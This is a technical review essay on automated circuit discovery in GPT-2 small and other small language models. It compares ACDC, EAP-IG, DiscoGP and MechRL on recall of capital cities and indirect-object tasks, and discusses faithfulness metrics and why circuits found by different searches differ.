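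Goodfire had transcoders for GPT-2 small but tested them on numbers, and Hanna and colleagues traced how a different model recalls a capital. Their list of ready-made transcoders covers Gemma, Llama and Qwen models but not GPT-2 small. It is unclear whether anyone has used transcoders to trace the recall of a capital through GPT-2 small's MLP layers. The experiment looks feasible, with currency prompts as a control.

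## Automated circuit searches and circuits that are not unique (2023 to 2026)

Transcoders break the MLP layers into features. Automated circuit searches instead leave the components whole and look for the connections between them that a behaviour depends on. They also test whether the selected parts can produce the answer without the rest of the model, which Lv and colleagues did not do for capitals.

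Automated searches have produced circuits for recalling capital cities in GPT-2 small, but the more faithful ones have at least 650 connections and come without an explanation of what each part does. Studies from 2026 also found that two searches for the same behaviour can return circuits that share few connections.

### How a program finds a circuit

The searches treat the model as a graph whose nodes are the 144 heads, the 12 MLP layers, the input embeddings and the output logits. An edge connects each node to every later node that reads its output, and a head has separate edges for its queries, keys and values. A head in layer $\ell$ can read from the embeddings and from 13 components in each earlier layer, so it has $3(13\ell + 1)$ incoming edges. In total, the heads have 31,320 incoming edges, the MLP layers have 1,014 and the logits have 157. These add up to 32,491, the same number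 that *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives.

A toy model with three edges shows how the main methods work. Heads A, B and C send the numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ to the later layers, which turn them into the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome":

$$y = c \cdot \min(a + b,\ 2)$$

On the France prompt, A and B both write 2 and C writes 1, so $y$ is 2. On the second prompt, which asks for the capital of Japan, A and B write 0 and $y$ is 0. C still writes 1 because it carries only the word "capital".

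ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, works backwards from the output and tests one edge at a time. It replaces the edge's value with the value from the second prompt, and removes the edge if the output changes by less than a threshold. If ACDC tests A first, it removes A, because B alone reaches the cap of 2 and the output doesn't change. Removing B would then lower $y$ to 0, so B stays. C writes the same number on both prompts, so ACDC removes it. The resulting circuit contains only B, but if ACDC had tested B first, it would have kept A instead.

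Testing thousands of edges one by one is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from the gradient of a loss, here $L = -y$. If an edge carries $z$ on the first prompt and $z'$ on the second, its score is

$$s = (z' - z)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}$$

On the France prompt, $a + b$ is 4, well above the cap, so a small change in either number has no effect. The gradient is therefore zero, and EAP misses both heads. To avoid this, Hanna and colleagues average the gradient over several blends of the two prompts' embeddings, a method they call EAP-IG (for integrated gradients). In the toy model, the five blends they use give $a + b$ values of 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4. The gradient is −1 at the first two and 0 at the others, so it averages −0.4. A and B then each score $(0 - 2) \times (-0.4) = 0.8$, and C scores 0. A greedy procedure builds the circuit from edges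 with large scores.

DiscoGP, the method that Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, introduced, learns which parts to keep. It multiplies each edge, and optionally each weight inside the components, by a mask entry of 0 or 1, and adjusts the mask by gradient descent. Training has three aims:

- The circuit should give a high probability to the full model's own answer.
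- The rest of the model, with the circuit cut out, should be indifferent between the candidate answers.
- The mask should keep as few parts as possible.

DiscoGP sets a removed edge to zero instead of giving it the value it has on another prompt. In the toy model, this makes C essential, because $y$ is 0 without it. DiscoGP could return either A and C or B and C.

### Capitals in GPT-2 small

Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG on six tasks. In the one factual task, the model reads "Tirana, the capital of" and should answer "Albania". The second prompt names another capital, such as Brasilia. The task's 190 examples cover nearly every country, including many that GPT-2 small may have learned little about. The researchers wanted circuits with 1% to 2% of the edges (325 to 650) that keep at least 85% of the model's performance. On all six tasks, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as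 EAP's.

However, this question gives the capital and asks for the country, the reverse of "The capital of Albania is". A head whose weights turn Albania into Tirana may not do the reverse, so the task is a poor test of L9H8. The paper uses the country-to-capital direction only to compare how much circuits overlap.

Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, searched for a circuit on "The capital of France is". MechRL trains a single program by reinforcement learning to prune the graph for many tasks. EAP-IG first reduces the graph to its 3,000 top-scoring edges, and the program then cuts edges in batches until it decides to stop. Its twelve training behaviours were four versions each of indirect-object identification, comparing years and completing Python documentation. Capitals were one of seven further tasks that Khadka used to test whether the pruning skill transfers. The score compares the circuit's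 predictions with the full model's:

$$f = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{cut}}}$$

Here KL is the divergence between the two output distributions, and $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{cut}}$ is the divergence when every edge carries its value from the second prompt.

| Search for the country–capital circuit | Edges | Score $f$ |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC, best of three thresholds | 113 | 0.72 |
| MechRL without further training | 753 | 0.843 |
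| MechRL after brief training on capitals | 650 | 0.892 |
| EAP-IG, scored by logit difference | 3,000 | 0.89 |
| EAP-IG, scored by KL divergence | 3,000 | 0.92 |

Random circuits the same size as the 753-edge circuit scored about zero, so the choice of edges matters, not just their number. The full model also scored about zero when the 753-edge circuit was removed.

Recalling capitals was the only one of ten tasks on which ACDC never reached a score of 0.9. It reached that score with 84 edges for comparing years and 211 for indirect objects. Khadka concludes that ACDC cannot capture capital recall faithfully, but the test covered only three thresholds. A lower threshold would keep more edges, and with every edge in place the score is 1 by definition. The result does show that no small set of edges was enough.

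There are at least two possible reasons. Recall of each capital may depend on many weak contributions, none of which passes ACDC's threshold alone. That would fit Lv and colleagues' failure to find a few clear inputs to the mover heads. Alternatively, different countries may need different edges, so a circuit for all of them would have to include every country's route. Searching for a circuit one country at a time could distinguish these explanations, and it would take little compute because Khadka used only twenty pairs of prompts per task.

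### Other facts and larger models

DiscoGP's factual task is broader, with 9,543 facts over 12 relations from PARAREL, a collection of reworded factual prompts. Yu and colleagues report that their circuits keep nearly all of the model's performance on their tasks, and that removing the circuits reduces performance to chance.

Facts are a hard case for a learned mask because the mask could store some of the answers. Naming one of 100 possible answers takes fewer than 7 bits, so 9,543 facts need about 63,000 bits. GPT-2 small's heads and MLP layers have 85 million weights, and a mask over them makes a yes-or-no choice, which is one bit, for each weight. Accuracy on the facts used to train the mask is therefore weak evidence that the model stored them in the parts the mask keeps. Accuracy on facts not used in that training would be much better evidence.

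Yu and colleagues also found the important attention weights mostly in lower layers and the important edges mostly in upper ones. They say this supports a two-stage account of recall like those of Meng and Geva. But 77% of all possible edges into heads end in layers 6 to 11, so most randomly chosen edges would end there too.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, searched directly for circuits that recall facts. Their results come from GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 large and TinyLlama, not from GPT-2 small. They ran ACDC, replacing removed values with zeros, on facts whose answers the model already ranked among its top ten predictions. They then tested the circuits on other facts.

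| GPT-2 medium, right answer in top ten | Edges | Circuit, facts used to build it | Full model, new facts | Circuit, new facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 451 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Language of a country | 329 | 100% | 16% | 75% |
| Country of a landmark | 278 | 60% | 16% | 36% |
| Native language of a person | 92 | 76% | 50% | 76% |

For capitals, the full model itself failed on every new fact, so the test can't show whether the circuit generalises.

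For languages, the circuit does much better than the model it comes from. Yao and colleagues suggest that other components had been adding noise. A simpler explanation is that the circuit promotes the names of languages in general. A few languages are official in many countries, so top ten predictions full of common languages would often include the right one. The study's random circuits all scored zero, but that doesn't rule this out. Checking whether the circuit ranks Portuguese as highly for Japan as for Brazil would help test this explanation.

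### A list of connections is not yet an explanation

It is unclear whether L9H8 and L10H0 belong to any of the circuits for GPT-2 small. Khadka compared six of the seven transferred circuits with heads named in earlier studies, but left out capitals because no sparse circuit for them had been published. A comparison was possible, because Lv and colleagues had already named heads for the capitals question in GPT-2 small. Yao and colleagues' circuits come from other models, where the same labels refer to unrelated heads.

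Finding L9H8 in a circuit of 650 edges would be weak evidence anyway, because such circuits can include most of the model's components. The edges into the head would be more informative. If L9H8's values came only from the embeddings and the first MLP layer, that would support the idea that the head's own weights look up some capitals. Edges from later MLP layers would suggest that the head passes on information those layers wrote at "France".

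Of the four levels of explanation, the searches provide only location. Khadka says that MechRL does not interpret what each component computes. A circuit built by hand can also give each component a role. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes 16 components for capital prompts in a larger model, whose heads run at least to layer 21. Nine MLP layers build up the representation of the country, and seven heads attend to the country and promote its capital. The paper does not explain how the weights perform these roles.

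The score also depends on what replaces the removed parts. In the toy model, B alone is perfectly faithful when C keeps its value from the Japan prompt, but useless when C is set to zero. Hanna and colleagues' second prompts keep the words "the capital of", so a circuit that scores close to 1 distinguishes Tirana from Brasilia but may still lack parts needed to name a country.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured the difference by running ACDC on the indirect-object task with both kinds of replacement at the same threshold. The circuits averaged 353 edges when the replacement values came from other prompts and 2,195 when they were zeros. Yu and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues' hand-built circuit drops to near-random accuracy when zeros replace the averages used in the original test. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) report in *Circuit Discovery,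 Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that Miller and colleagues had found that the choice of replacement can reverse the ranking of search methods.

### Two circuits that share 96 edges

Chen and colleagues asked whether a behaviour has a single circuit at all. They first ran DiscoGP on the indirect-object task, using edges only. They then searched again with an added penalty for reusing edges from the first circuit, the set $R$:

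$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

$E$ is the set of all edges, and $\sigma(l_e)$ is roughly the probability that the new mask keeps edge $e$. In the toy model, if the first search returned A and C, the second would return B and C. It would include C despite the penalty because no circuit works without C.

In GPT-2 small, the two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both ranked the right name above the wrong one in every test sentence. They shared 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in either circuit, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, though two random sets of those sizes would share only about 46 edges. Without the penalty, two searches that differed only in their random starting values produced circuits that overlapped by 18.5%, so the penalty explains part of the low overlap.

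The circuits also have more in common than the edge count suggests, because they differ mainly in how they connect largely the same components. They include 68% and 73% of the graph's nodes, and the overlap between those nodes is 64%, compared with about 54% for random sets of the same sizes.

Chen and colleagues repeated the penalised search to obtain 20 circuits, which averaged 929 edges each and had 11 edges in common. Random circuits of that size would almost certainly have no edge common to all 20. A circuit made of only the 11 shared edges still reached over 90% accuracy. This suggests that the circuits share a small core to which many different edges can be added, rather than being 20 independent ways to do the task.

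The first circuit's completeness test supports the same conclusion. Removing the first circuit leaves all but 96 of the second circuit's edges in place, yet the remaining model performs at about chance. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial to the second circuit, or the remaining edges outside that circuit disrupt it.

### The three-edge circuit

Chen and colleagues searched the 11-edge core for the smallest part that still works. They found three edges that form a single path from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, from there to the values of L10H7, and from L10H7 to the output. With this path alone, the model ranks the right name higher 86.7% of the time. When they excluded all three edges, no search found a circuit that reached 80%.

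They then split the sentences by the order of the names and found sparse, accurate circuits for each half that avoid all three edges. They conclude from this that no edge is indispensable. But the split makes the task easier, because the answer is always the first name in one half and always the second name in the other. A circuit could therefore find the answer from its position, without detecting which name occurs twice.

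Chen and colleagues also cut the core edges from the otherwise intact model. Cutting any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but cutting any two reduced it to about 31%. That drop is hard to explain, since guessing between the names would give 50%. Wang and colleagues had also found that L10H7 makes the right name less likely, so weakening this head should have raised accuracy. The result needs replication before anyone builds on it.

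To explain why circuits differ, Chen and colleagues propose the Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis, which holds that a task has many faithful circuits with little overlap. In their proof, they assume that each edge adds a fixed amount to the logits. There are so many ways to choose edges that at least two of them must have almost the same total effect. If the right answer leads by a large enough margin, those two choices produce the same predictions. This counting argument shows only that two circuits can resemble each other, and Chen and colleagues assume without proof that both also resemble the full model.

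How much circuits differ also depends on the search objective. With Edge Pruning, another method that learns a mask, pairs of indirect-object circuits overlapped by as little as 6.4% when the circuits only had to get the name right. The minimum overlap rose to 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

These experiments tested GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on identifying indirect objects, several kinds of grammatical agreement and completing Python documentation, but not on factual recall. Circuits for recalling capitals may be just as variable, but nobody has shown this.

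### Different connections, the same computation

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) dispute the inference that circuits with different edges use different mechanisms. Jingcheng Niu also co-wrote the DiscoGP paper and *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. The team used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence of tokens and must continue it when it recurs. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training text.

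The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also swapped internal activations between rare and common tokens and found them interchangeable. They conclude that ACDC picks one of many equivalent sets of edges, much as it picks A or B in the toy model.

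A test might find no difference because it is too insensitive to detect one. To check their method for this problem, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on two rules, copying from the prompt and answering from a memorised table. The method distinguished the rules in the six models where direct ablation had confirmed that the rules used separate components. This makes it promising for factual recall, where copying is a common confounder, but the main experiments cover only copying and subject–verb agreement.

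They also found that how a circuit is tested can hide such differences. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of a component if the search selects any of them. In the Pythia models, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

### When the prompts mix several mechanisms

Changing the prompts can also reveal real differences. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) combined two unrelated tasks in one dataset, addition and finding which object is in a box. In Llama-3.1 8B, the addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes, while the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition and 0.60 on boxes. A circuit from the mixed dataset scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, and these high scores did not reveal that it combined two mechanisms.

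They then varied the form of a single task. In GPT-2 small, they compared seven pairs of indirect-object variants, such as sentences with two people and sentences with three. In six pairs, only one of the two circuits worked on the other variant, and in the seventh, neither did. Across three models and four tasks, both circuits worked on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs.

Edge overlap was a poor guide to whether circuits transfer. The pairs that failed in both directions had a median overlap of 45%, far more than the 4.1% between Chen and colleagues' two successful circuits. The studies select edges differently, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but they are a good reason to test circuits on each other's prompts instead of counting shared edges.

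Rai and colleagues did not test factual recall either, but their result is relevant to it. Larger models use different layers to recall a fact than to guess one. If GPT-2 small does the same, and it recalls the capital of France but guesses that of an obscure country, a search over both prompts could return one faithful circuit that combines the two mechanisms. They propose grouping prompts by their edge scores before searching. For capitals, this could show whether prompts about well-known and obscure countries fall into separate groups.

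### Does the model use the circuit it contains?

Yu and colleagues prefer zeros because values from another prompt still carry information about the task. Hanna and colleagues repeat the warning that zeros can break a model even when the removed parts were unimportant. Both are right, and the choice depends on what the researcher wants to learn. Zeros show what a circuit can do alone, while values from a similar prompt show which parts carry the difference between the two prompts when the rest of the model runs almost as usual.

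Learning the mask makes the problem with zeros worse, because training can adapt the mask to the damage they cause. There are about $2^{7200}$ ways to choose 1,158 edges from 32,491, and training favours any choice that gives the right answers, whether or not the intact model gets them that way.

The three-edge circuit is probably an example. L10H7 receives no input for its queries and keys, so it should spread its attention evenly over the sentence. Its values still come from the first MLP layer, and for most words its weights lower the logit of the word it reads. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head lowers the logit of "John" about twice as much. This leaves "Mary" with the higher logit of the two, although both names may have fallen below thousands of other words, which the accuracy measure does not take into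 account.

In the intact model, L10H7 attends mainly to "Mary" instead. If this reading is correct, the isolated circuit gets the right answer from a head that normally works against that answer. The circuit exists in the weights and performs the task well above chance, but it does not describe how the intact model performs it.

The same could happen with capitals. L9H8's weights map some countries' bare embeddings to their capitals, so a search could find a short path from the embeddings through L9H8 to the output. That path might produce a few capitals on its own even if, on a normal run, the information came mostly from MLP layers at the country's position. Using path patching to replace France's values with Italy's along this path alone would measure how much the intact model relies on it.
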